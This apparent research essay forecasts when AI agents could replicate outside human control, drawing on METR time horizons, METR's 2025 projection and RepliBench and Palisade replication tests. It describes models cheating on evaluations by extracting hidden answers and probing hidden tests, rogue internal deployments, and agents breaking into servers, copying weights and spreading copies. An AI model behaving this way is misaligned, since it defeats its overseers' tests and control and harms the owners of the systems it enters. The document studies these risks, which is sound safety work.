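Two METR contractors and a researcher checked the longer tasks for 16 features that make real work harder, such as a changing environment, a resource that runs out, or a likely mistake that permanently lowers the best possible score. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

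Agents did worse on messy tasks than expected from the tasks' length. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8.1%. If these are percentage points, an agent with a 50% chance of success on a task of average messiness would have about a 26% chance on an equally long task with three more points. On a logistic curve with the slope typical of METR's agents, making the task 3.4 times longer would lower the success rate by the same amount. This would push a forecast date back by about six months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by about a year if they double every seven months.

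Keeping an agent running online for a year would probably have at least nine of the messiness features. Extending the straight line to nine gives the agent about a 3% chance of success, and adding one more feature makes the chance negative. So the line can't be right at that level of messiness, and the suite has no tasks that messy to which a better curve could be fitted.

The effect of messiness could be smaller than it appears, even on METR's own tasks. METR picked features that it expected to make tasks harder for agents, and longer tasks tended to be messier, so the effects of length and messiness are hard to separate. Messiness accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in success that length does not explain.

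More important for a forecast, agents improved about equally on tidy and messy tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no plateau in the messier group, though they did not rule out slower progress on real software engineering work. Even the messier tasks were fairly tidy compared with running a business.

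### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a follow-up that applied the same method to mathematics contests, scientific questions, questions about videos, computer use, driving and simulated robots. Horizons again grew exponentially, but from very different levels. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because agents misread the screen.

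A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If replication depended on this skill, the forecast date would be 19 to 24 months later at the faster growth rate and 37 to 47 months later at the slower one. The comparison is from 2025, so it is better evidence of how far apart two skills can be than of how well agents use screens now. An agent may be able to avoid using a screen, because many hosts and payment companies accept instructions directly from other programs.

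Newer figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how well coding agents do the company's own research work. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour jobs without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, roughly a tenth to a twentieth of the work week that recent models reportedly manage on evaluators' tasks.

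The agents' performance also varied a lot between jobs. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Both jobs resemble parts of replication, since watching a training run is similar to keeping a server going, and a large model needs inference code to run across many chips. But a replicating agent might not have to write that code itself, because anyone can download good programs for running open-weight models.

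Naam finds a bigger gap at the 80% success rate. He estimates the horizons that METR's trend implies for particular models and compares them with horizons on real work at the companies that made them. The trend's horizon is 33 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. When he instead uses the best model available on 1 September 2026, the trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

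These ratios depend on how Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the trend's horizons. He also discusses the objection that some of the jobs people give to agents are impossible, which could matter a great deal at the 80% level. If nobody could have done 15% of the jobs as assigned, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A forecaster who works with 50% horizons should therefore not simply use a ratio of 33 or 41.

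### Passing a test and satisfying a person

METR also ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks from a trial with experienced open-source developers, and checked its code with both automatic tests and manual review. The code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. The trial shows that people's impressions are a poor substitute for such checks. Developers took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, yet thought the tools had made them faster.

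A reviewer may reject working code because it is badly documented or hard to maintain. An agent installing a copy of itself needs only code that runs, so the test result is more relevant to that step. If the agent sells software to pay for its server, the reviewers' verdict is more relevant, because a customer has to accept the work.

In November 2026 METR published results on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, one task had models design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

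Recent models had nevertheless improved. METR rated the test designs of models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with Faisal's report that no model met the bar on tasks that rely heavily on judgment, but Faisal may have been describing such tasks as a group. The bar for test design must also be below the level at which a design would be useful to METR's staff.

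An agent could replicate without being good at research or philosophy, so these results are only indirect evidence. They are most relevant to decisions where nobody has written down what counts as success, such as which business to start or when to abandon it. They provide almost no evidence about how agents would handle opponents, since nobody was trying to make the models fail.

### If the gap stays the same

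Suppose an agent's horizon in the real world is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks. Write g for this gap, so that g is 10. The waiting time becomes

waiting time = d × log₂(g × H* / H₀)

A gap of a factor of g adds d × log₂ g to the wait, where d is the doubling time. Since log₂ 10 is 3.3, a tenfold gap adds 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and 23 months if it is seven.

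The earlier illustration assumed a horizon of 40 hours and a threshold of one work month, or 167 hours. Without a gap, agents would reach the threshold in seven months at the faster rate. A tenfold gap would cut their effective horizon to four hours and add 12 months to the wait, for a total of 19. By then, their horizon on METR's tasks would be 1,670 hours. The gap would add the same 12 months if the threshold were a work year.

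A forecast could easily count the same difficulty twice here. If the threshold is a month (167 hours) because a skilled person would need that long to keep an operation going against opposition, it already includes the work the opposition causes. The gap should cover only the extra disadvantage agents have compared with people on that kind of work.

### If the gap widens

The gap grows if agents learn the missing skills more slowly than they learn software skills. One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. It has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program could also check whether an agent has survived, by testing whether its server is still running, but a developer training for survival would have to wait weeks or months for each result.

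Suppose the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours, while the horizon for dealing with people and institutions doubles every 12 months from four hours. The gap grows from 10 to about 50 after one year and 250 after two. If replication needs a 167-hour horizon in the slower skill, then

waiting time = 12 × log₂(167 / 4) = 65 months

The software doubling time doesn't appear in this calculation, so faster progress in software wouldn't change the date unless it also sped up the slower skill.

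Naam argues that the gap is widening, but his evidence from OpenAI covers only four months. With the growth rates in the example, the gap would widen by a factor of only 1.7 in that time, or 2.2 if the real-world horizon had stopped growing. A change in the jobs could produce a difference of this size. Staff probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

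The evidence for a constant gap, mainly METR's 2025 messiness ratings and comparison across domains, covers a longer period but much tidier work. A better test would give successive models the same realistic jobs for a year or more, but Matt Putz of METR, who worked on the November update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Choosing a route that suits the agent

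Both calculations assume that a replicating agent needs the skills it is worst at, but it may be able to avoid tasks that require them. A benchmark averages an agent's results over tasks that somebody else chose, whereas a replicating agent could choose its own. For example, if it is poor at persuading customers but good at finding flaws in software, it could look for companies that pay for reports of them.

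Security work is particularly important because METR's suite already includes it. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only six samples covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance on tasks of two to four hours. Most came from security contests, in which an agent has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text. The post argues that a developer could lengthen a model's measured horizon just by training it on these contests. If developers do so, the horizon may be a better guide to an agent's skill at security than at ordinary software work.

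Kwa and colleagues also found that models from early 2025 did much better than earlier ones at security contests, working out how a finished program operates, and defeating an opposing strategy. The study's suite included five tasks that required code robust to an adversary. The gap between the suite and the real world may therefore be fairly small for the technical part of an attack.

Security contests still leave out most of what makes real attacks risky. The organizers guarantee that there is a way in, the agent knows it has succeeded as soon as it finds the hidden text, and nobody investigates afterward. An agent that breaks into a company's system and gets noticed would have succeeded in a contest, but it may have made its own survival less likely.

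An agent also gains less from choosing its own methods when a step has few alternatives. Suppose an agent has three ways to earn money, which work 10%, 20% and 90% of the time, and two ways to get computing power, which work 5% and 30% of the time. A forecaster who averaged the options would multiply 40% by 17.5% and predict that the agent succeeds at both steps 7% of the time. An agent that picks the best option for each step would succeed 27% of the time, nearly four times as often. But even a perfect way of earning money would raise its success rate only to 30%, because getting computing power would still fail 70% of the time.

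The agent also has to know which options suit its abilities. Kwa and colleagues found that agents had become much better at tasks that require awareness of their own limitations, though every model they tested still struggled with them. An agent that overrates its ability to talk to bank staff might lose its account before it finds a better way to get paid.

### Defenses that improve

A benchmark task that takes a person eight hours this year will still take eight hours next year, but the time needed for replication can change. When a bank loses money to a new kind of fraud, for example, it changes its checks and the fraud stops working. If a skilled person then needs more time to stay in operation, the replication threshold has gone up.

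Suppose defenders' efforts double the threshold every m months, while agents' horizons double every d months. The number of doublings between them then shrinks at a rate of 1/d − 1/m per month, and

waiting time = log₂(g × H* / H₀) / (1/d − 1/m)

If agents perform as well in the real world as on the benchmark, and the threshold doubles every 12 months, the seven-month wait in the earlier example becomes 11 months. At the slower growth rate, the wait rises from 14 months to 35, because the defenders offset a larger share of the agents' progress. If the threshold grows at least as fast as the length of tasks agents can complete (m ≤ d), agents never reach it.

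The table applies the different assumptions to the same example, with a horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks and an initial threshold of 167 hours. The sizes of the gap and the 12-month doubling times are invented.

| Assumption | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No gap, fixed defenses | 7 months | 14 months |
| Constant tenfold gap, fixed defenses | 19 months | 38 months |
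| Constant tenfold gap, threshold doubling every 12 months | 28 months | 90 months |
| Missing skill doubling every 12 months from 4 hours, fixed defenses | 65 months | 65 months |

Actual defenses would not improve this smoothly. Companies may do little about replicating agents until one causes serious damage, and then do a lot within weeks. The first agents to succeed would face the defenses in place before that response, so today's threshold is roughly right for forecasting when they arrive. But a forecast of when a population of agents could last for years has to include how companies would respond.

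Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems or spot suspicious accounts. If their tools improve at the same rate as the agents, m could be close to d. The benefit depends on how quickly organizations install the improvements, and a small hosting company may take much longer than a large bank.

The threshold could also fall. As ordinary businesses use agents to rent servers and pay bills, more companies will design their services for agents. A replicating agent would then need to deal with fewer people, and a hosting company with thousands of legitimate agents among its customers couldn't simply refuse them all. Cheaper hardware would also lower the threshold, since the agent wouldn't have to earn as much.

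Improving defenses are an even bigger problem for an agent that has already escaped. The trend describes the best model available at each date, while a running agent keeps the same weights by default. Suppose it starts with an effective horizon of 334 hours, twice the threshold. If the threshold doubles every 12 months, the agent's margin is gone after a year, even if developers have released much stronger models by then. To last longer, it would have to improve itself or switch to a newer model's weights.

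## METR's November 2025 projection and how it has fared

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, is the fullest published example of an evaluator using the time-horizon trend to judge replication risk. METR projected that OpenAI's models would have 50% time horizons below 20 hours for the next six months, and concluded that rogue replication by such models was very unlikely. The OpenAI models that METR measured did stay below 20 hours through the spring of 2026, although a model from June cheated so often that the result is less certain. Nobody has tested the conclusion about replication in a comparable way.

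### Why METR looked ahead

A dangerous model could cause harm inside the company that built it before anyone outside could test it, so METR wanted to draw some conclusions about models that OpenAI had not finished yet.

METR's earlier report on GPT-5 had covered "further incremental development", meaning any improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later considered this somewhat circular, because it defined the next models by how little they would improve. The new report covered a period of time instead.

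METR first checked that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fit the existing trend. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This was between what a seven-month and a four-month doubling time would predict. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens (short chunks of text) per attempt, its largest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond five million, so the budget was probably not limiting the model's performance.

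### From 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours

METR then projected the horizon in four steps:

1. It resampled its data at random many times. Each resample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a current horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. It dated that horizon 60 days earlier than the model's release, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally.
3. It extended the horizon forward at the growth rate from the same resample.
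4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons. With 1,000 resamples, for example, only 25 would be higher.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

METR took the horizon and the growth rate from the same resample because their errors can be correlated. A resample with many tasks that suit recent models can make the latest horizon longer and the trend steeper. If METR had drawn them separately, it would have paired many of the longest horizons with ordinary growth rates, and the worst case would probably have been lower.

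The 60-day shift gives each projection two more months of growth. That raises the projected horizon by 22% if the doubling time is seven months, and by 41% if it is four.

METR's worst case for April is about five times the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Reaching it in the roughly seven months from the shifted starting date would take 2.3 doublings, or one every three months. From the top of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, the horizon would need to double only about every six months. Much of METR's caution therefore came from uncertainty about how capable the model already was.

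METR thought most reasonable versions of this calculation would give an upper bound below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours in the rest of its argument, which added a margin of 0.6 doublings. METR had chosen the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. It later received confidential information, which outsiders can't check, that made it more confident in the 20-hour figure.

Resampling can't show how likely the trend is to break, so the 97.5th percentile doesn't mean that METR was 97.5% sure. METR excluded exceptional algorithmic breakthroughs and especially large increases in computing power from the projection. It also noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months, so the trend might prove less informative than it hoped.

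### From 20 hours to "very unlikely"

An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half the time on tasks longer than 20 hours. METR expected the agent's 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or five hours, so the agent would also fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game.

METR had very few tasks longer than 20 hours, but it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two that people had to score by hand: writing a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and building a text adventure game from a specification. The model failed all five attempts at each, including three by an earlier version, and earned partial credit only once, on the stargazing program. GPT-5 had also failed both tasks.

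METR had also seen agents that could solve hour-long coding problems make catastrophic mistakes at real-world tasks such as stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. It expected rogue replication to be harder still, with police and fraud teams working against it. It therefore judged that, over the next six months, OpenAI's agents were unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend the resources they would need. After also allowing for the gap between benchmarks and the real world, it called the threat very unlikely.

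This judgment is reasonable, but METR didn't base any of it on a measurement of replication. The vending machine is the closest METR came to evidence about whether an agent could support itself. METR's two reasons for doubting how well agents would do in the real world also overlap, because opponents are part of what makes the real world harder than a benchmark.

### What METR took on trust

METR could not have reached its verdict from test results alone. OpenAI assured it that:

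- nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities or trained it directly to hide misaligned reasoning
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results
- OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve the model's performance drastically
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight

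METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR said it understood this review as a check for confidential material and had not changed its conclusions in response. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

The assurance about suppressed capabilities matters because a model that deliberately did badly would make the projection too low. METR looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. An automated monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of an earlier set of artificial examples. METR thought the model probably couldn't mislead it significantly without leaving signs, but described its evidence for this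 as weak.

### How far the robustness checks move the bound

METR also checked whether faults in its tests could be hiding a much longer horizon. It read many of the runs that an earlier version of the model had failed, and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Leaving them out lengthened both the model's horizon and GPT-5's by about 28%, so the comparison between the two did not change. This procedure is biased in the agent's favor, because METR looked for faults only in tasks the agent had failed.

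Cheating was the other large effect. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed that the model had cheated in 14 of them. METR counted those 14 runs as failures.

| Treatment | 50% horizon | Doublings above the main result |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min | 0 |
| Without the seven flawed tasks | 3 h 28 min | 0.4 |
| Counting cheating as success | about 3 h 48 min | 0.5 |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min | 1.0 |

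METR said that even the last of these, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, seemed far from concerning. That is fair for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself, but the projection is more sensitive, because doubling the starting horizon at the same growth rate also doubles the projected horizon. Either change alone would raise the April worst case to between 17 and 19 hours, still under 20, but both together would raise it to about 26. METR did not publish a projection on that basis, and 26 hours might still be too short for replication, but the 20-hour bound depended on how METR handled a few tasks and 14 runs.

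Switching to OpenAI's own Codex scaffold did not lengthen the horizon. METR measured a horizon below one hour with it, probably because OpenAI designed the scaffold for a different kind of work.

METR estimated the longest horizon its tasks could measure by using a hypothetical composite agent that matches the best real agent on every task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven flawed tasks. The worst case for April was therefore near or beyond the longest horizon METR had shown it could measure, so METR would need harder tasks to check the projection.

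### Converting the bound to the new suite

METR did add harder tasks, which changed the scale. The projection used version 1.0 of the suite, while nearly all the horizons for 2026 models come from version 1.1. When METR (2026) introduced the new version in January, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and that of GPT-5 by 55%. The horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by about 37%, from 2 hours 53 minutes (a slightly revised figure on the old suite) to 3 hours 57 minutes.

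If the same range of increases applies to longer horizons, the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes corresponds to between 15 and 21 hours on version 1.1, and the 20-hour bound corresponds to between 22 and 31 hours. This conversion is rough because it is based on models with much shorter horizons, but comparing the unconverted numbers would make the projection look worse than it was.

| Model | Developer | Released | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
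|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | about 6.5 hours at most |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | about 6.5 hours at most |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5.7 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, but see below |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

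### OpenAI's models

The projection should be tested against OpenAI's models, because METR estimated the growth rate from them and limited its conclusion to them. The three OpenAI models from before April that METR measured were all far below the bound. GPT-5.4's time horizon was only half a doubling above that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after about four months, which is roughly the pace of the old trend of doubling every seven months.

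This is weak support for METR's method, because the bound was easy to satisfy. OpenAI's horizon would have had to double about every eight weeks to grow from 2 hours 42 minutes at the model's release to 20 hours by the end of April. Many mediocre methods would have correctly ruled that out. The record is also incomplete, since METR lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it has no horizon.

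The projection was about what OpenAI had internally in April, and public releases are a poor guide to that. Under METR's 60-day assumption, OpenAI could have had a model internally in late April that was as capable as one it released in late June. That makes GPT-5.6 Sol the most relevant model. METR (2026) evaluated Sol in June and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

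Counting these attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it removes all the data on several of the long tasks that would show where the model starts to fail. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these measurements robust.

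Cheating had mattered much less for earlier models. Smith gives GPT-5.4's figures with and without cheating in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*.

| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours | 0.5 doublings |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 1.2 doublings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | over 4.6 doublings |

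In seven months, the treatment of cheating went from a minor check to the largest source of uncertainty in the result. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 4.6 doublings represent more than 16 months of progress.

It isn't clear which figure is better for forecasting replication. An agent that steals the answer hasn't shown that it could write the program, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill at software. But a replicating agent wouldn't have to follow a tester's rules, and it would need to be able to get around restrictions. Counting every such attempt as a failure ignores that skill. The 270-hour figure doesn't measure it either, because a flaw in a test environment may be much easier to exploit than one in the systems of a bank or cloud provider.

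METR still believed that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on these was sensible when the direct measurement was so poor, but it limits how useful Sol is for scoring the projection. If METR used the trend to decide which horizon was plausible, Sol isn't independent evidence that the trend held.

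### Other developers, and the rest of the year

Anthropic's models were closer to the bound. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. That is below the converted range of 15 to 21 hours for METR's worst case in April, though METR's projection for February would have been lower. The model's true horizon could be much shorter, because several ways of fitting the curve gave a little over five hours when METR (2026) left out the public tasks and corrected for errors in the human times.

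Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours is above the raw figure of 13 hours 25 minutes, but it could be below or above both the worst case and the 20-hour bound after conversion, because the suite can't reliably distinguish 16 hours from 30. METR did not claim that its bound covered the whole industry, and anyone who had extended it that far would have been unable to say by April whether it still held.

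The bound was meant to hold only through the spring, and by the end of the year it no longer described OpenAI's models. Faisal reports a work week, or about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. Going from 3 hours 57 minutes to 40 hours takes 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months over the year, ignoring the further change to version 2 of the suite. Anyone who concluded from GPT-5.4 in March that the old seven-month trend was back would have expected about 13 hours by November.

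Forecasters could also overreact to the spring's results by raising their estimates too much. After Opus 4.6 appeared, Cotra raised her guess for the time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100, on the sort of software tasks in METR's suite. With a month of the year left, the reported time horizon is well above her original guess and well below the new one.

### Why a good horizon forecast doesn't confirm the verdict

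METR's conclusion combines a forecast that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours with a judgment that agents with horizons below 20 hours can't carry out rogue replication. The 2026 measurements are evidence only about the forecast.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a 97.5% chance to the horizon staying below 20 hours. They think an agent has a 2% chance of being able to replicate if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is

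0.975 × 0.02 + 0.025 × 0.30 = 2.7%

Learning that the horizon did stay below 20 hours lowers this only to 2%. A skeptic who thinks that agents with horizons below 20 hours have a 20% chance of being able to replicate would start at 20.3% and end at 20%. The two still disagree almost as much as before, because they differ on how likely such agents are to be able to replicate, not on the horizon.

A horizon above 20 hours would not have refuted the verdict either, because METR never said that a longer horizon would be enough.

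The fact that no OpenAI model escaped and spread during those months is also weak evidence for METR's judgment, since an agent would have had to steal its weights first and might never have tried. To test the judgment, someone would have to give an agent the weights and a reason to replicate, then see how far it got against realistic opposition.

### METR's later verdicts

METR does not appear to have published another conclusion about rogue replication based on projected time horizons. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It drew no corresponding conclusion about replication, though it said that limited capability was still the more important constraint on catastrophic loss of control. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues is also about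 capabilities relevant to AI research.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the closest thing to a successor. It examined "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, meaning groups of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

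Replicating inside the company is a different problem from replicating outside it. An agent inside may already have access to its own model and plenty of computing power, so it could avoid having to steal the model or rent computers. But the company owns all the hardware and can switch it off.

The findings do bear on METR's November 2025 judgment. METR found that agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating adversaries than at software tasks where progress is easy to check. Those are the weaknesses it had expected to prevent rogue replication. This time its evidence went beyond the vending machine example and included information from the companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

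METR's examples of tasks that an agent at the 20-hour level would fail have held up less well. One was to rebuild a Flash video game by interacting with it. By June 2026, METR was reporting that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing their source code, in tasks that would take people weeks. The tasks come from MirrorCode, a benchmark METR developed with the research group Epoch AI. This result makes the hypothetical game a weaker example, though it doesn't establish that agents would succeed at it half the time.

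METR also warned in May that it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

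## Direct tests of replication and the forecasts drawn from them

Instead of using task length, evaluators can ask agents to replicate, record how often they succeed, and extrapolate the success rate. They then don't have to guess how many hours of human work replication corresponds to. Success rates have climbed quickly, and by May 2026 the best agent was passing a simple test four times in five. But each of these tests is much easier than replicating in the real world, and researchers have barely tested whether the copies would survive.

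### RepliBench and its separate skills

In 2025 UK AISI published RepliBench, which separately tests the skills an agent would need to replicate. Its 20 task families cover all four parts of replication that the institute distinguishes. None of the seven frontier models it tested could do everything. They were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for instance at navigating a provider's website, but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. In one of the harder tasks, an agent has to copy itself to another machine in a network, and the copy then has to do the same.

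The strongest published result is for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten attempts per task and needed only one to succeed. This scoring is generous because, if attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 6.7% of attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

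UK AISI did not claim that an agent able to pass every component could replicate from start to finish. An agent can do each step well and still lose track of the overall task between steps.

The institute later reported that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. One can check roughly whether this matches the growth in time horizons. On METR's curve, the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks grow in proportion to the horizon raised to the power β, which is typically about 0.9. The odds here rose by a factor of

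(0.60 / 0.40) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 28.5

To produce that rise, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 28.5^(1/0.9), or about 41, which is 5.4 doublings. The doubling time was about 4.5 months if the two measurements were two years apart, 3.4 months if they were 18 months apart, and 5.6 months if they were 30 months apart. METR's January 2026 estimates for models since 2023 were 4.3 and 5.4 months, depending on the task suite. So replication skills may have improved about as fast as software skills in general, although two scores are weak evidence.

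### Palisade's rise from 6% to 81%

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined the steps that RepliBench had tested separately. Each agent had to break into a server, copy over a language model and the software to run it as an agent, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered when queried.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%), and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its runs and GPT-5.1 in all 85, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers this improvement the new part of the result.

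The table shows where the improvement came from. It gives the number of runs that reached each stage, excluding those in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Broke in | Transferred the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

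All three models almost always broke in, so nearly all the gain came from installing the copy. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights, while Opus 4.5 usually transferred them and launched the software but couldn't get the copy to answer. Between those two models, the rate in the final column rose only from 6% to 16%, but the share of runs that transferred the weights rose from 22% to 86%. A forecaster who tracked the stages would therefore have had more warning of Opus 4.6's result than one who looked only at the final column.

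A single replication test is informative about the trend for only a few model generations, which makes it hard to extrapolate from. Forecasters could not extrapolate a trend from the 85 failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, yet four months later GPT-5.4 succeeded a third of the time. Once a model succeeds 81% of the time, the test has little room left to measure improvement in its successors.

The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, rather than themselves, because their developers keep their weights private. The Qwen models tried to copy their own weights and succeeded less often. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-center chip, succeeded in 33%.

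Copies could repeat the process. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the initial prompt. More systematic trials with Qwen3.5-122B used three servers, each with a different flaw, and the success rate fell from 19% at the first to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. For the number of copies to grow at those success rates, each copy would need to make between 5 and 16 attempts, on average, before someone shut it down.

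### How easy the Palisade test was

Air and colleagues gave each server a single simple flaw and none of the defenses a company would normally add. The servers held login details that real ones rarely expose and had chips powerful enough to run the model. The agents knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the real world is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which they did not test.

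In an earlier experiment, the older model Qwen2.5-32B replicated in 70% of attempts when researchers gave it direct access to the target machine. That is more than twice the best result for the newer Qwen models, which had to break in and then hand the work over to a second agent. A replication score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the researchers supplied.

The published rates also exclude refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. It replicated the model in 33% of the runs it attempted, or 15% of all runs. The 33% figure is the better measure of ability, especially for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. It should not be used to estimate how often a model would comply with such a request.

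The test may have understated what the models can do in some respects. Air and colleagues used general-purpose scaffolds and trained none of the models for the task. When a Qwen model complied with the request but failed after the handover, it was usually because the model ran out of room for text or a transfer timed out.

### Horizons beside replication scores

Four of the models in the Palisade test have horizons on version 1.1 of METR's suite, in the tables given earlier.

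| Model | 50% horizon | Success in Palisade's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 81% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, as they should if the horizon predicts success at replication. A logistic curve through Opus 4.6 and either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4 reaches 50% at a horizon of seven or eight hours, which can serve as a threshold for this particular test.

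That figure is uncertain because the horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. If the horizon is 66 hours, the top of its interval, the same calculation gives 13 to 21 hours. If it is 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, then Opus 4.6 has a horizon no longer than those of the two models it beat easily, and the relationship would disappear.

On METR's usual curve, an increase in horizon from 5.3 to 12 hours would lift a 16% success rate to about 29%, but the rate rose to 81%. One likely reason is that METR's curve averages over many tasks of varying difficulty, while Palisade's headline figure comes from repeated runs of one task. On a single task, a slight improvement can take an agent from failing nearly every run to passing most of them. If that holds for other replication tests, agents could go from rarely passing to usually passing in little more than one doubling of the horizon, or about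 four months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Qwen3.6-27B is a possible exception to the pattern. It tied with GPT-5.4, although a model that small probably has a much shorter horizon. The setup may have helped it, since the Qwen models could hand the installation to a second agent that started afresh, whereas GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session. If the setup matters this much, a threshold calibrated on one setup may not apply to another.

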